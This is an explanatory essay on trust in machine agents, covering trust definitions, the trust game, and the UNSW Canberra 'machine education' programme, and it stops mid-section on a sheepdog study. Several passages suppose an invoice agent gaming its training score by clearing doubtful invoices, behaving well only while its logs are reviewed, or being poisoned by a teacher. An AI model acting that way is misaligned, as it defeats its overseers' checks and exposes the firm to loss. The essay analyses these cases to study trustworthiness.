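# Trust in machine agents and how it depends on the capabilities they acquire

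## What does it mean to trust a machine agent?

Trust in a machine agent is a person's or organisation's willingness to give the agent a task and so bear the loss if it fails. A machine agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence, such as a program that books travel or a car that drives itself. Research on trust in machines has borrowed from psychology, philosophy and engineering, which define trust in slightly different ways. Since 2017, a group of researchers around UNSW Canberra, in Australia, has argued that machines should be educated to acquire the capabilities on which trust depends.

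A finance manager at a small firm might let a software agent pay the suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends the money from the firm's account. The manager is the truster, the agent is the trustee, and paying invoices is the entrusted task. On most days this saves an hour of dull work, but the firm loses money if the agent pays a forged invoice, pays a real one twice, or acts on an email falsely claiming that a supplier has changed its bank.

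*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes trust as a social contract in which the truster delegates a task and takes on the risk that the trustee is untrustworthy. By accepting the task, the trustee promises, at least implicitly, to be trustworthy. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), whose definition is much cited, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can watch or control that party. The last condition matters for machines because a manager who approves every payment before it leaves the bank has delegated little more than the typing. Trust on this definition also comes before the risky act, so a manager can be willing to rely on an agent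 without ever switching it on.

Trust differs from cooperation and predictability, though both can look like it from outside. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a strong boss would punish any foul play. Similarly, a manager might happily use an agent she does not trust if the bank blocks every transfer to an unknown account. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Nobody risks telling him anything, because everyone can predict how he will react. An agent that pays every invoice with a valid-looking order number is just as predictable, and a fraudster could exploit that.

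Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trustee that would justify the delegation. Trust and trustworthiness do not always go together, since people can trust deceivers and withhold trust from honest people, as Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust*, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the agent is for the task in question. Drawing on experiments by Dzindolet and others, Abbass and colleagues distinguish two failures of calibration. Disuse is refusing a machine that does the job better than the person, and misuse is handing the job to a machine that does it worse. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, keep these terms and add abuse, which means using a system where it does not belong. They also argue that designers should calibrate users' behaviour toward a machine rather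 than their reported trust, because the two can differ and only behaviour can be observed directly.

People have to calibrate their trust in an agent task by task, because they always trust it with something in particular. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, describes trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with a valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after C. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. The babysitter means well and may paint beautifully, but has acted in an untrustworthy way by taking charge of more than the parents handed over. An invoice agent does the same if it renegotiates a supplier's contract because the prices looked high. How much A trusts B also depends on how much C includes. A manager may think highly of an agent but trust it with very little, for example by letting it pay only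 the broadband bill.

Reliance is weaker than trust. People rely on something, such as a calculator or a lift, when they act on the expectation that it will work, without attributing any commitment to it. Whether anyone can do more than rely on a machine is disputed, but the grounds for expecting a machine to do well need sorting out first.

### Grounds for trust, and the capabilities they call for

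Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a trustee trustworthy. Ability is competence in the domain at hand. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the trustee wants to do the truster good. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. Abbass and colleagues restate integrity as a match between the trustee's actions and the truster's values, and benevolence as a match between those actions and the truster's goals and motivations. These definitions suit machines better because an observer can look for a match in behaviour without first deciding whether a machine wants anything.

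Muir, who studied how people work with automated systems, arrived at a different three by combining the sociologist Barber's analysis of trust with work by Rempel and others on trust between people. In the form that Abbass and colleagues give, the trust of person i in agent j is a sum of expectations:

T_ij = E_i(P_n + P_m) + E_i(TCP_j) + E_i(FR_j)

P stands for persistence, the expectation that the natural order (n) and the moral and social order (m) will continue, so that experience is a guide to the future. TCP is technically competent performance, which for Barber ranges from routine skill through the use of rules to expert knowledge. FR is fiduciary responsibility, which matters when the truster cannot judge the trustee's competence and must rely on the trustee to meet its obligations anyway. Patients rely on surgeons in this way, as does a manager on any agent whose work she has neither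 the time nor the skill to check.

Applied to the invoice agent, the six grounds call for overlapping but distinct capabilities.

| Ground | What the manager has to expect | Capability it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent can handle the invoices this firm receives | Competence at the task, odd cases included |
| Benevolence | The agent serves the firm's purpose as well as the wording of its instructions | Working out what the user is after, and raising problems nobody asked about |
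| Integrity | The agent holds to rules that the firm accepts | Keeping within set limits when a shortcut would finish the job sooner |
| Persistence | Next month's behaviour will resemble last month's | Stable conduct across software updates and unfamiliar invoices |
| Technical competence | Routine, rules and judgement are all good enough | Competence at each level, and reporting where it runs out |
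| Fiduciary responsibility | The agent puts the firm's interest first where nobody is checking | Honest reports of its own work, and care over whose messages to rely on |

Muir's model came with practical advice, mostly about calibrating trust. Users should learn how the automation works, see data on its competence and get ample practice using it. The standard of acceptable performance should be visible to them, and they should be free to decide which functions to hand over. When trust is poorly calibrated, someone should find out which expectation is responsible. For example, a manager who doubts the agent's arithmetic needs different evidence from one who doubts that it would admit a mistake.

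Muir adds the expectations together, which is open to question because a great deal of competence can then make up for a lack of responsibility. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) instead multiplies how strongly the truster believes that the trustee will have the opportunity to act, that it has the ability, and that it will in fact do the job. The third value is itself the product of values for intention and persistence. Suppose the manager puts opportunity at 0.95 and ability at 0.99, but puts only 0.5 on the agent stopping at a suspicious invoice when stopping slows it down. The average is about 0.81, while the product is about 0.47. For payments the product seems more accurate, since a failure in any one of the three is enough to lose the money. However, multiplying assumes that the three beliefs are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone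 acknowledge. With fraud they are not, because a forger who makes the circumstances hostile also makes the task harder.

The breakdown also distinguishes between arrangements that have the same overall chance of success. A mediocre agent dealing with honest suppliers can succeed as often as a good agent under constant attack. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that a person might reasonably accept one arrangement and refuse the other, and that the two need different remedies. The mediocre agent needs training or replacement, while the good agent needs a safer setting, such as a rule that suppliers confirm any change of bank by telephone.

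### The trust game

How likely does success have to be before delegation makes sense? Abbass and colleagues model trust as a game between two players, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| The truster does not trust | 0 | 0 |
| The truster trusts and the trustee honours it | G | Z |
| The truster trusts and the trustee defects | −R | W |

G is the truster's gain if the trustee cooperates, and R is the truster's loss if the trustee defects. G is positive, and the trustee's payoff for defecting (W) is larger than its payoff for cooperating (Z), so the trustee always gains more by defecting. When G + Z is larger than W, the game is a social dilemma, because the two players together get more from honoured trust than the trustee gets by defecting. A simpler version in the same paper fixed the loss at 1 and gave both players G when the trustee cooperates.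 That tied the truster's temptation to trust (G) to the trustee's temptation to defect (1 − G), and the general version separates them.

A threshold follows from the truster's payoffs by ordinary expected-value reasoning. Let p be the probability that the trustee honours the trust. Trusting brings G with probability p and costs R with probability 1 − p, while not trusting brings nothing. Trusting therefore pays on average when

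pG − (1 − p)R > 0, which rearranges to p > R/(G + R).

If a correct payment saves the firm 1 pound of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs it 9 pounds, the probability p of a correct payment has to exceed 0.9 for the firm to gain from using the agent. On larger invoices, where the saving is still 1 pound but a mistake costs 99, p has to exceed 0.99, so the manager can accept fewer than one mistake in a hundred payments.

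Higher stakes require more evidence. An agent that gets 95 per cent of payments right is reliable enough for small invoices but not for large ones. It still has a better than one in three chance of making twenty payments without a mistake, so a perfect record over twenty payments is weak evidence that the manager should trust it with large invoices.

Two features of the real case make trust harder to justify. First, a payoff of zero for not trusting assumes that the invoices would otherwise go unpaid at no cost or benefit to anybody, but usually a clerk could handle them. If doing the work by hand is worth b to the firm, the same algebra requires p > (R + b)/(G + R). With G = 1, R = 9 and b = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Second, some losses could ruin the firm. Expected value treats a large enough p as compensation for any loss, but Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable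 damage that applies regardless of the odds or the potential gain. With G = 1 and R = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.999, which an agent at 0.9999 passes, but the manager may still sensibly refuse if losing 1,000 would close the firm.

It is less obvious what Z and W stand for when the trustee is software. The invoice agent has no use for the money, but suppose its developers scored it during training on the number of invoices it cleared. Clearing a doubtful invoice would then have earned a higher score than stopping to ask, so W would have been larger than Z when measured by that score, the only payoff that shaped the agent. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues distinguish inductive trust, which extrapolates from past behaviour, from social trust, which becomes necessary once the machine pursues goals of its own that may differ from the user's. Social trust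 requires the truster to work out what the machine stands to gain, as well as looking at its record. Andras and colleagues add moral trust, which rests on a shared sense of right and wrong, and find that computer science has hardly explored it.

### Trust, or only reliance?

Some philosophers would object that everything described so far is reliance rather than trust. Baier distinguishes the two by what the truster counts on. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Trust, on her first approximation, is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Baier was writing about people, but by her test, depending on the invoice agent looks much like depending on Kant's habits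 to tell the time, unless the agent has something that deserves to be called good will.

Ryan argues that AI is not something we can trust. He distinguishes three accounts of trust, all of which require that the truster has confidence in the trustee, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet those conditions. The affective account also requires the trustee to act out of goodwill, moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan replies that AI feels nothing, so nothing matters to it. The normative account requires the trustee to be a fit subject of blame, which a machine is not. AI satisfies the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, but Ryan denies that such a prediction is trust.

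Ryan's best evidence is a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter. An employer with sexist attitudes treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but if they know his reason, it would be odd for them to say they trust him. If he lapsed, they would be disappointed but hardly betrayed. Ryan says much the same of a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani imagines feeling let down, but concedes it would be unfair to speak of betrayal when the robot could not have done otherwise. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks. Present agents that can do many kinds of work don't fit that label well, but a wider range of skills does not by itself give them feelings or make them accountable.

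Abbass and colleagues also deny that people can trust today's machines, but for a different reason. They hold that a trusting relationship needs two parties who both understand what trust is. If the machine has no concept of trust, the human has only confidence in its performance, and when it fails people blame the manufacturer. They call this a guiding principle and allow that others may see such cases as another form of trust. Engineers might be able to remove this barrier, but they have no obvious way to remove Ryan's. Language models can now define trust and reason about broken promises, though it is unclear whether that amounts to having the concept. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Mayer and colleagues follow, uses "confidence" differently, to mean the state of someone who never considers the alternatives, like a person who leaves home each morning without a weapon. In his terms,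 a manager who weighs the risk of using the invoice agent and goes ahead is trusting it.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that only a being with goals and beliefs can trust, but that it can trust something that has neither. The core beliefs are that the trustee is competent and that it is disposed to do what the truster needs. If the trustee has a mind, disposition includes willingness, persistence and self-confidence. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that "trust" adds nothing to talk of calculated risk in commerce. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that it would add nothing if trust were only a probability, but reply that nobody reasons that way. A father worried about the boy walking his daughter home asks what the boy is like, and estimates the probability from the answer.

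More recent writing has tried to extend trust to machines without claiming that they care. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics, appeals to ordinary speech. People think they trust their own well-kept car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, and any theory on which they are all mistaken has to explain the mistake. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) explains talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* (2023) treats the everyday usage as an indirect reference to the people and processes behind the technology. But the metaphor fits the two cars poorly. They could be the same model from the same factory, and the speaker distrusts the one that has missed its safety tests. One could say that the speaker really distrusts the neighbour, but the distrust would remain if the neighbour sold the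 car to somebody careful, at least until the brakes were fixed.

On Simion and Kelp's account, which *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) sets out, trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An artefact's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it has gained through a history of successful performance. Goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but is not required for it, so an agent that dependably pays genuine invoices and stops at forged ones can be trustworthy without feeling anything about the firm. Of the positions here, this seems the most useful for judging machines, because it requires an agent to do what it is for as well as have a good record, and people can specify and test whether it does what it is for. It is fair to question whether "obligation" is the right word for what a designer intends, as Ryan surely would.

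### What the dispute changes

People do form an attitude of trust towards machines, and Israelsen and Ahmed list nearly a dozen studies that found it. The disagreement is over whether that attitude is appropriate for machines, which matters in practice mainly for deciding who is responsible for a loss. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. He argues that if a software fault causes a self-driving car to crash, the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by pointing to the car's autonomy. Likewise, a firm that says an agent betrayed it cannot recover its losses from the agent. On Ryan's view, the manager relies on the agent and trusts, or does not trust, the company that sold it. People already do this with complicated products. Andras and colleagues note that a car buyer trusts the manufacturer and does not need to trust each worker who made a part. Trusting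 the seller saves effort, but the seller's reputation is evidence about the agent only to the extent that the seller has tested it on work like the buyer's.

The dispute also affects what evidence people look for. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (2024) uses the term naïve trust for trust that grows from watching a machine perform well and rests only on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The case of Potter's employer shows the danger, even without any appeal to goodwill. Potter behaves well because of the sanctions, so he may stop if they are removed. Similarly, if an agent stops at doubtful invoices only when its logs are under review, its record will look perfect until the reviews end. People therefore have reason to ask what an agent's good behaviour depends on, even if they don't believe that software has motives in any rich sense.

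The manager stands to gain 1 pound or lose 9 on each invoice, so she needs a better than 90 per cent chance that the agent will pay correctly, whether she calls her attitude trust, confidence or reliance. Whichever word she uses, she can overestimate or underestimate that chance, and the forged invoice costs the firm the same amount.

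## Where did the idea of educating machines for trust come from?

The idea of educating machines so that people can trust them joins two fields that developed separately. Researchers in machine teaching study how to choose and deliver the material a machine learns from, usually so that it learns faster or performs better. Researchers in trusted autonomy study how people and machines can safely hand tasks to one another. A group at UNSW Canberra combined the two in a 2017 workshop poster, and the same circle of researchers wrote the papers that developed the idea over the next four years.

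### Teaching machines

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might build a machine with the mind of a child and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Leu and Tang (2019), in *On educating machine learners*, treat this as the forerunner of their subject, because the machine's intelligence would come from teaching rather than from programmed logic or knowledge. They observe that for decades afterwards, researchers worked extensively on how machines learn but paid little attention to how to educate them.

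Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work was an early exception. *Machine Education* (Abbass, Elsawah and colleagues, 2020) describes how he taught a machine a "semi-realistic artificial language" by enlarging its memory in steps while keeping the difficulty of the language the same. Elman advised starting small and moving from simple experiences to complex ones. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues introduced curriculum learning, which applied this advice to the training material instead of the learner's memory. To speed up training, they trained their network first on easy examples, such as geometric shapes that varied little, then gave harder examples more weight until every example counted equally.

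A curriculum fixed in advance works only if its designer knows what the learner will find easy. Researchers often used a rule of thumb, such as putting short sentences before long ones. In 2010 Kumar and colleagues instead chose the next examples based on the learner's progress, and in 2015 Jiang and colleagues combined such feedback with the teacher's prior knowledge. Leu and Tang see parallels between these approaches and schooling led by the teacher, the student, or both.

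Also in 2015, Zhu gave the teacher's problem a general mathematical form. The teacher starts from the model the learner should end up with and looks for a small training set that will produce it. Singla and Zhu (2017), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate how much smaller this set can be than a random one. Suppose a learner must find a cut-off point between 0 and 1. It needs on the order of a thousand random examples to get within a thousandth of the point, but a teacher who knows the answer can do it with two, one on each side. Nobody has a finished model of a trustworthy invoice agent to copy, so a teacher who wants to produce one must first work out what to aim for.

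### Trusted autonomy

Work on trusted autonomy began with the worry that some software could not be fully tested. In *Trusted Autonomy*, Huhns and Buell (2002) pointed to software that was starting to plan combat missions and would one day run supply chains and control spacecraft for years without human contact. Such software can't be fully tested because nobody can foresee every situation it will meet. They argued that people will have to trust it anyway and need a principled basis for doing so. They distinguished trust from security, which covers who an agent is and what it may do, whereas trust concerns whether the agent chooses the right action among those it is allowed to take. For example, an invoice agent with permission to pay suppliers can misuse that permission without any security breach.

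Huhns and Buell wanted designers to give agents an explicit ethics that people understood and endorsed, along with social laws similar to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, rather than to educate them. They suggested that a robotic tank whose ethics included the value of each human life would not run over its own troops to complete an assignment. They left open whether an explicit philosophy would help agents cope with unanticipated emergencies. This is a large gap, because unanticipated situations were the reason people needed to trust agents.

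Abbass and colleagues (2015) credit Huhns and Buell with coining the term "trusted autonomy". They thought the original version too narrow because it covered only Internet agents and assumed that a computer could calculate trust. Their version covers any pairing of people and machines, and adds that an agent must be free to refuse a task and must tell the delegator what it can do. They also count an agent's values and motives among its capabilities, alongside its body and software. An agent therefore needs several abilities besides skill at the task, and a curriculum might teach them.

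A year later, in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data*, Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016) conjectured that lack of trust was the main obstacle to autonomous systems. They spent much of the paper on the reverse question of how a machine could trust a human. The machine would have to verify the person's identity, estimate their intentions, and judge how far to trust them in the circumstances. At this stage, Abbass and colleagues expected these abilities to come mainly from sensors and mathematical models of trust.

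The group was also studying the trust game, in which the trustee gains more by betraying trust than by honouring it. Abbass's slides from about 2015, *On TRUST in Humans and Machines*, put the payoffs at 100 dollars and 70 dollars respectively. An engineer can respond by preventing or penalising betrayal, or by trying to produce a trustee that doesn't choose it. The second approach requires a way to shape what the trustee values, and the UNSW Canberra researchers came to think that education could provide it.

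### The 2017 poster

In December 2017, Leu, Lakshika, Tang, Merrick and Barlow presented the poster "Machine Education - The Way Forward for Achieving Trust-Enabled Machine Agents", which proposed combining curricula, trust and machine values. Members of the group had already worked on each topic. Three of the five had written about trusted autonomy with Abbass. Leu and Abbass had built a program that learned the elementary skills of Sudoku separately before combining them to solve whole puzzles. Merrick had compared value systems for robots that explore and learn on their own initiative.

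Leu and Tang argue for the combination in their 2019 survey, citing the poster for the goal of trustworthy AI. A machine that learns from its surroundings and its peers may learn the wrong things, so its designers cannot assume that it will do its job without harming or obstructing others. If it works in a team, it also has to judge when to accept help and when to hand over control. They conclude that a curriculum should give the machine training-induced values, which are stable preferences about how to act that it learns through experience. They allow for fixed rules but prefer not to depend on them. When the machine moves to a new team or mission, its educators can teach it again.

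Training matters to trust because much of what a learning machine does comes from it, but this argument does not show that values acquired through training are more dependable than written rules. An invoice agent trained on a hundred forgeries may have learned to protect the firm or only what those forgeries looked like. The term "value system" also came from Merrick's work on robots that explore, and a preference for exploring is very different from a preference for honesty.

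By 2019 the research on education for trust was much narrower than the argument for it. Leu and Tang found very few studies, and most of those were about keeping a learner accurate when an adversary tampers with its data. The five researchers who wrote the poster had run one of these studies. They deliberately mislabeled some of the handwritten digits in a training set, then used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, to search for a training order that would reduce the harm. The experiment is relevant to ability, as Mayer and colleagues define it, but hardly to integrity or benevolence.

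### The workshop

The poster appeared at *Teaching Machines, Robots, and Humans*, a workshop at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In their announcement, the organisers gave the subject as machine teaching and invited work on its theory, its links to other kinds of machine learning, attacks on learning systems, educational technology, and new applications such as social robotics. They did not list trust among the topics.

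Singla and Zhu's slides list fifteen posters, and only the UNSW Canberra title mentions trust. At least four of the others were about human learners, with titles such as "Optimizing Human Learning" and "Predicting Recall Probability to Adaptively Prioritize Study". Several covered technical topics such as transferring what one network has learned to another, tuning a network's parameters, or speeding up reinforcement learning with simulators. "Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching" was probably the closest to the UNSW Canberra poster, since people have some reason to trust a system whose decisions they can follow. Other presenters may have discussed trust without mentioning it in their titles.

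The UNSW Canberra group also used the word "education" differently from its hosts. Singla and Zhu sorted teaching problems by who teaches whom, and they applied "education" to machines that teach people. Their example of a machine teaching another machine was an attack. They offered "persuasion" and "poisoning" as synonyms for teaching, because the same mathematics describes a helpful teacher and a saboteur. This matters for trust because a method that can lead a learner to any chosen target will work for whoever chooses the target. Machine teaching supplies only methods, but educating a machine for trust also requires an account of which targets are good.

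Researchers in machine teaching held the workshop, and one of its fifteen posters proposed machine education as a route to trust. Leu and Tang later called the workshop the first meeting dedicated to machine education and perhaps the most important milestone in the field's history, which is a stronger description than the programme supports.

### When did the field begin?

Writers on the subject disagree about when it started.

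| Account | Starting point | What began then |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS | Early 1990s | The search for optimal training sets, within computational learning theory |
| Abbass and colleagues (2020) | Elman, 1993 | Teaching a machine in steps from simple to complex |
| Leu and Tang | Bengio and colleagues, 2009, with Turing as a forerunner | Explicit study of how to educate a machine |

The dates differ largely because the writers are dating different things. Learning theorists asked how few examples a perfect teacher needs, while Elman asked how a limited learner comes to master a language. Leu and Tang's choice of 2009 is harder to defend, since Elman had already taught a machine in planned stages, and they themselves call it only arguably the debut. None of the three starting points concerns trust. Someone interested in trust would do better to start with Huhns and Buell in 2002, who stated the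 problem, and the 2017 poster, which proposed education as the answer.

### From values to assessments

In their 2020 paper, Abbass and colleagues took more inspiration from schools than from machine learning. They complained that experts in algorithms, with little grounding in teaching methods, had done most of the work so far. One of them, Eleni Petraki, came from the University of Canberra's Faculty of Education. They separated machine education, the design of the whole programme, from machine teaching, the delivery of its material. They also wanted designers to express assessments in a form that mathematics and logic could verify, to ensure that the machines were trustworthy. Leu and Tang had relied on the values a machine would pick up from experience, whereas Abbass and colleagues also wanted evidence that the machine had learned what its teachers intended.

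The boldest claims came in *A model of symbiomemesis* (2021), whose lead author was Abbass. Abbass and colleagues use "symbiomemesis" to mean a stable and trustworthy working relationship between people and autonomous machines. They argue that it depends on machine education and two-way communication, and they offer a formal model of it. The education would cover ethics, moral values and trust as well as the job. In UNSW Canberra's announcement, *Back to school*, the researchers compare this education to a university course. Teachers would break the job down into skills and smaller skills, and the machine would have to pass assessments to qualify for work alongside human experts.

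Abbass told the university that machine education was "possibly our only practically sound hope" for designing ethical, trustworthy, transparent and reliable AI. Even with "possibly", this claim needs an argument that the alternatives fail. Huhns and Buell had proposed explicit principles, and Leu and Tang had still allowed for fixed rules. A firm could also limit what its invoice agent can do, whatever the agent has learned. The announcement describes the group's ambition but gives no example of a machine that earned people's trust through such a course.

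### The community and its reception

The community was small and mostly local. Most of the authors worked at UNSW Canberra, the university's campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and the University of Canberra contributed expertise in language and education. Robert Hunjet, a co-author of the 2020 paper, worked at Defence Science and Technology, the research arm of Australia's defence department, and Abbass's slides on trust appeared on its website. The experiment with mislabelled digits went to the Asian Conference on Defence Technology, and Leu and Tang write of re-educating agents for different "missions". These connections suggest that the armed forces were an expected user of the research, but they do not establish who paid for it. Huhns and Buell, who drew several of their examples from warfare, had a grant from the United States' National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

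In 2019 Leu and Tang described the literature on machine education as a fairly small number of papers scattered across formal and informal outlets. They counted much of the existing work on curriculum learning as machine education, although most of it was meant to make training faster or its results more accurate. A year later, Abbass and colleagues still described the literature on machine teaching, machine education and curriculum design as in its infancy.

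Citation counts give a rough idea of how much attention this work received. The University of Canberra's research pages list 24 citations for *A model of symbiomemesis* and 2 for *Towards a systematic educational framework for human-machine teaming*, a related proposal by Mccall, Hussein and colleagues to let experts without mathematical training pass their knowledge on to AI systems. The counts may include self-citations, and they do not indicate whether anyone cited the symbiomemesis paper for its ideas about education rather than communication. They show that some researchers noticed the work, but not that it changed how anyone trains machines.

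The name "machine education" does not seem to have spread widely. The 2017 organisers preferred "machine teaching", and the UNSW Canberra researchers kept introducing new names for their larger vision, including "Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis" in 2015, "Trusted Cyborg Swarm" in 2016 and "symbiomemesis" in 2021. The changing names probably made the work harder for outsiders to find or recognise.

The idea has reappeared under other names. A 2026 paper on the "Digital Apprentice" argues that a machine's autonomy should be "earned, not assumed", which is close to the position of the UNSW Canberra group. The paper cites neither Abbass nor Leu, so it is not evidence of the group's influence, although its authors may have encountered the idea elsewhere. They may well have reached it independently, since people have long expected apprentices, surgeons and pilots to train and prove themselves before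 working alone.

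## How would a machine be educated to deserve trust?

To educate a machine, someone has to choose what it should learn, find material that will teach it, and decide what it must do to pass. Researchers in machine teaching have worked out the mathematics of finding that material. The UNSW Canberra group designed a scheme for the whole course, and its members had already tried similar methods on simulated sheepdogs.

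### Teaching as the inverse of learning

An ordinary learning program starts with data and looks for a model, meaning a set of numbers that fixes how it will respond to new cases, while a machine teacher works in the opposite direction. Let θ* be the model the teacher wants, D the set of training examples, and θ̂ the model the learner ends up with. In the form that Zhu published in 2015, and that Singla and Zhu restated with two co-authors in 2018, the teacher solves

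min over D and θ̂ of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η‖D‖₀

subject to

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖², summing over the examples (x, y) in D.

The lower line is the learner's problem. Each example pairs a case x with an answer y, ℓ is the penalty for getting that answer wrong, and λ sets how strongly the learner penalizes large numbers in its model. The upper line is the teacher's problem, which is to bring the learner's model close to the target while using few examples, where η is the penalty for each example used. The teacher can only change D, from which the learner's own procedure produces θ̂.

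Suppose the invoice agent has to learn the manager's limit, the amount above which she wants to see an invoice before it is paid. Invoices run from 0 to 10,000 pounds, her limit is 6,200 pounds, and the agent should learn it to within 100 pounds. If the agent learns from random invoices, it needs on the order of 100, because 100 invoices leave gaps of about 100 pounds and the limit could be anywhere in one of them. If it can ask questions, it can start by asking about 5,000 pounds and halve the remaining range with each answer, so seven questions narrow the range to 78 pounds. A teacher who knows the limit needs only two examples, an invoice for 6,150 pounds that the agent may pay and one for 6,250 pounds that it must refer. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) gives the general positions of the two examples as θ* − ε/2 and θ* + ε/2, where θ* is the limit and ε is the error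 the teacher will accept, here 100 pounds.

Two examples are enough only because the learner assumes that the rule is a single cut-off. If it could also consider rules about suppliers, dates or currencies, the same two invoices would fit many of them. If the invoice for 6,250 pounds came from a builder, for example, the agent might learn to refer builders' invoices. A curriculum for a flexible learner therefore has to rule out the wrong lessons as well as illustrate the right one, which takes many more examples.

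### What the teacher has to know

An obvious objection is that a teacher who already has the target model has no need to teach it. Singla and Zhu reply that a teacher can know something without being able to hand it over. A geologist knows how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, but cannot put that knowledge straight into a student's head, so she picks rocks that will bring the student to it. They also offer a more general version of the problem:

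min over D and θ̂ of TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η·TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

Teaching risk can be any measure of how dissatisfied the teacher is with the result, including the learner's error on a set of test cases. A teacher who uses test error does not need a target model θ*. Singla and Zhu give the example of someone who wants a program to extract certain information from web documents. She can point to good examples of what she wants but could not write down the model that finds it.

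This reply answers most of the objection for ordinary skills, since people can often recognise good work that they could not specify. It helps less with trust. The manager can recognise a correctly paid invoice, but she finds it harder to recognise an honest report about work she has no time to check, which is when she most needs the agent to be honest. To teach that kind of honesty, someone has to build cases where the teacher knows the truth and can score the report against it.

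The teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Suppose a learner must find θ in y = θx, and the true value is 1. A learner that simply fits the data gets it from the single example x = 1, y = 1. Many learners, though, shrink their estimates towards zero to reduce the effect of noise. From one example, such a learner estimates θ as xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. If λ is 1, it gets one half from the true example. The teacher can compensate by showing x = 1, y = 2, which is false but leads the learner to the right answer. But if λ is really 2, the same false example leads it to two thirds.

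Singla and Zhu distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every case correctly, from a lying one, who may give any case any label. They note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. Developers could face a mild form of this problem if they tried to make an invoice agent cautious by labeling some merely untidy invoices as forgeries. The false labels would work only if the developers had correctly judged how the agent learns.

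Leu and Tang argue that the teacher does not need to know how the learner works. Their example is a program that searches for good training material by trial and error, using only measurements of the learner's performance. Singla and Zhu's framework also includes a "blackbox" student, whose teacher supplies data and observes only the resulting teaching risk. A teacher can therefore do without a theory of the learner if it can make enough attempts, but it still needs a reliable way to score the results. It is also not guaranteed to find the best material, because even simple versions of the teaching problem are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

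### A curriculum in symbols

Machine teaching starts from a target and ends with a set of examples. Abbass and colleagues wanted a scheme that starts earlier, with what a user wants, and ends later, with evidence that the machine has learned it. In their scheme, a user has an intent I and wants an AI student T to fulfil it by performing a task K. A curriculum designer turns the intent into a set of skills S and a set of goals G, which measure whether the student has acquired the skills. The designer then writes a syllabus

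Y = (L, LP, FA, SA),

which consists of lessons, a lesson plan, formative assessments and summative assessments. Schoolteachers use formative assessments during a course to see how the learning is going and summative assessments at the end to see whether the student has passed. The whole curriculum is

C = (T, K, S, G, Y).

In these symbols, machine education means designing C and choosing a teacher R to deliver the syllabus to T. The curriculum includes the student because a course that suits one learner may fail with another, as the multiplier example shows.

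Abbass and colleagues divide the design work into three steps:

1. (I ∧ K) → (S ∧ G). The designer turns the intent and the task into skills and goals.
2. (S ∧ G) → Y. The designer turns the skills and goals into a syllabus.
3. (S ∧ G ∧ Y) → C. The designer assembles the full curriculum.

For step 1, they propose that users and experts build a model of the learning process together. The model treats each skill as a tank that fills as the student learns and drains as the student forgets. A controller compares the current level with the target and draws more lessons from a pool until the tank is full. The student starts on the next skill only after that. If a tank never fills, the designer knows which skill the student failed to learn.

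For step 2 they divide the training data into chunks that each teach one nameable concept. Their example uses invented data about swarms, with one inequality for slow swarms at medium range (3 × time + 5 × distance ≥ 150) and another for fast swarms over longer distances (5 × time + 2 × distance ≥ 100). A separate small network learns each inequality. The researchers then freeze both networks, and a third lesson combines them to tell the types of swarm apart. Because each network has a known function, a person can trace a mistake to the part that caused it.

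The published scheme leaves step 3 to future work, so it is incomplete. It is also general enough to fit any skill. A curriculum built with it addresses trust only if the designer includes trust-relevant capabilities in S and finds a way to measure them in G.

### Teaching a sheepdog

Members of the group published two studies in 2019 in which a simulated dog learned to herd simulated sheep. They wrote both before the scheme and did not use its symbols, but the parts match closely. The sheep follow a model by Strömbom and colleagues in which they stay near their neighbours and move away from the dog. When a sheep has strayed too far, the dog collects it by getting behind it and pushing it back towards the flock. When the flock is together, the dog gets behind it and drives it towards the goal.

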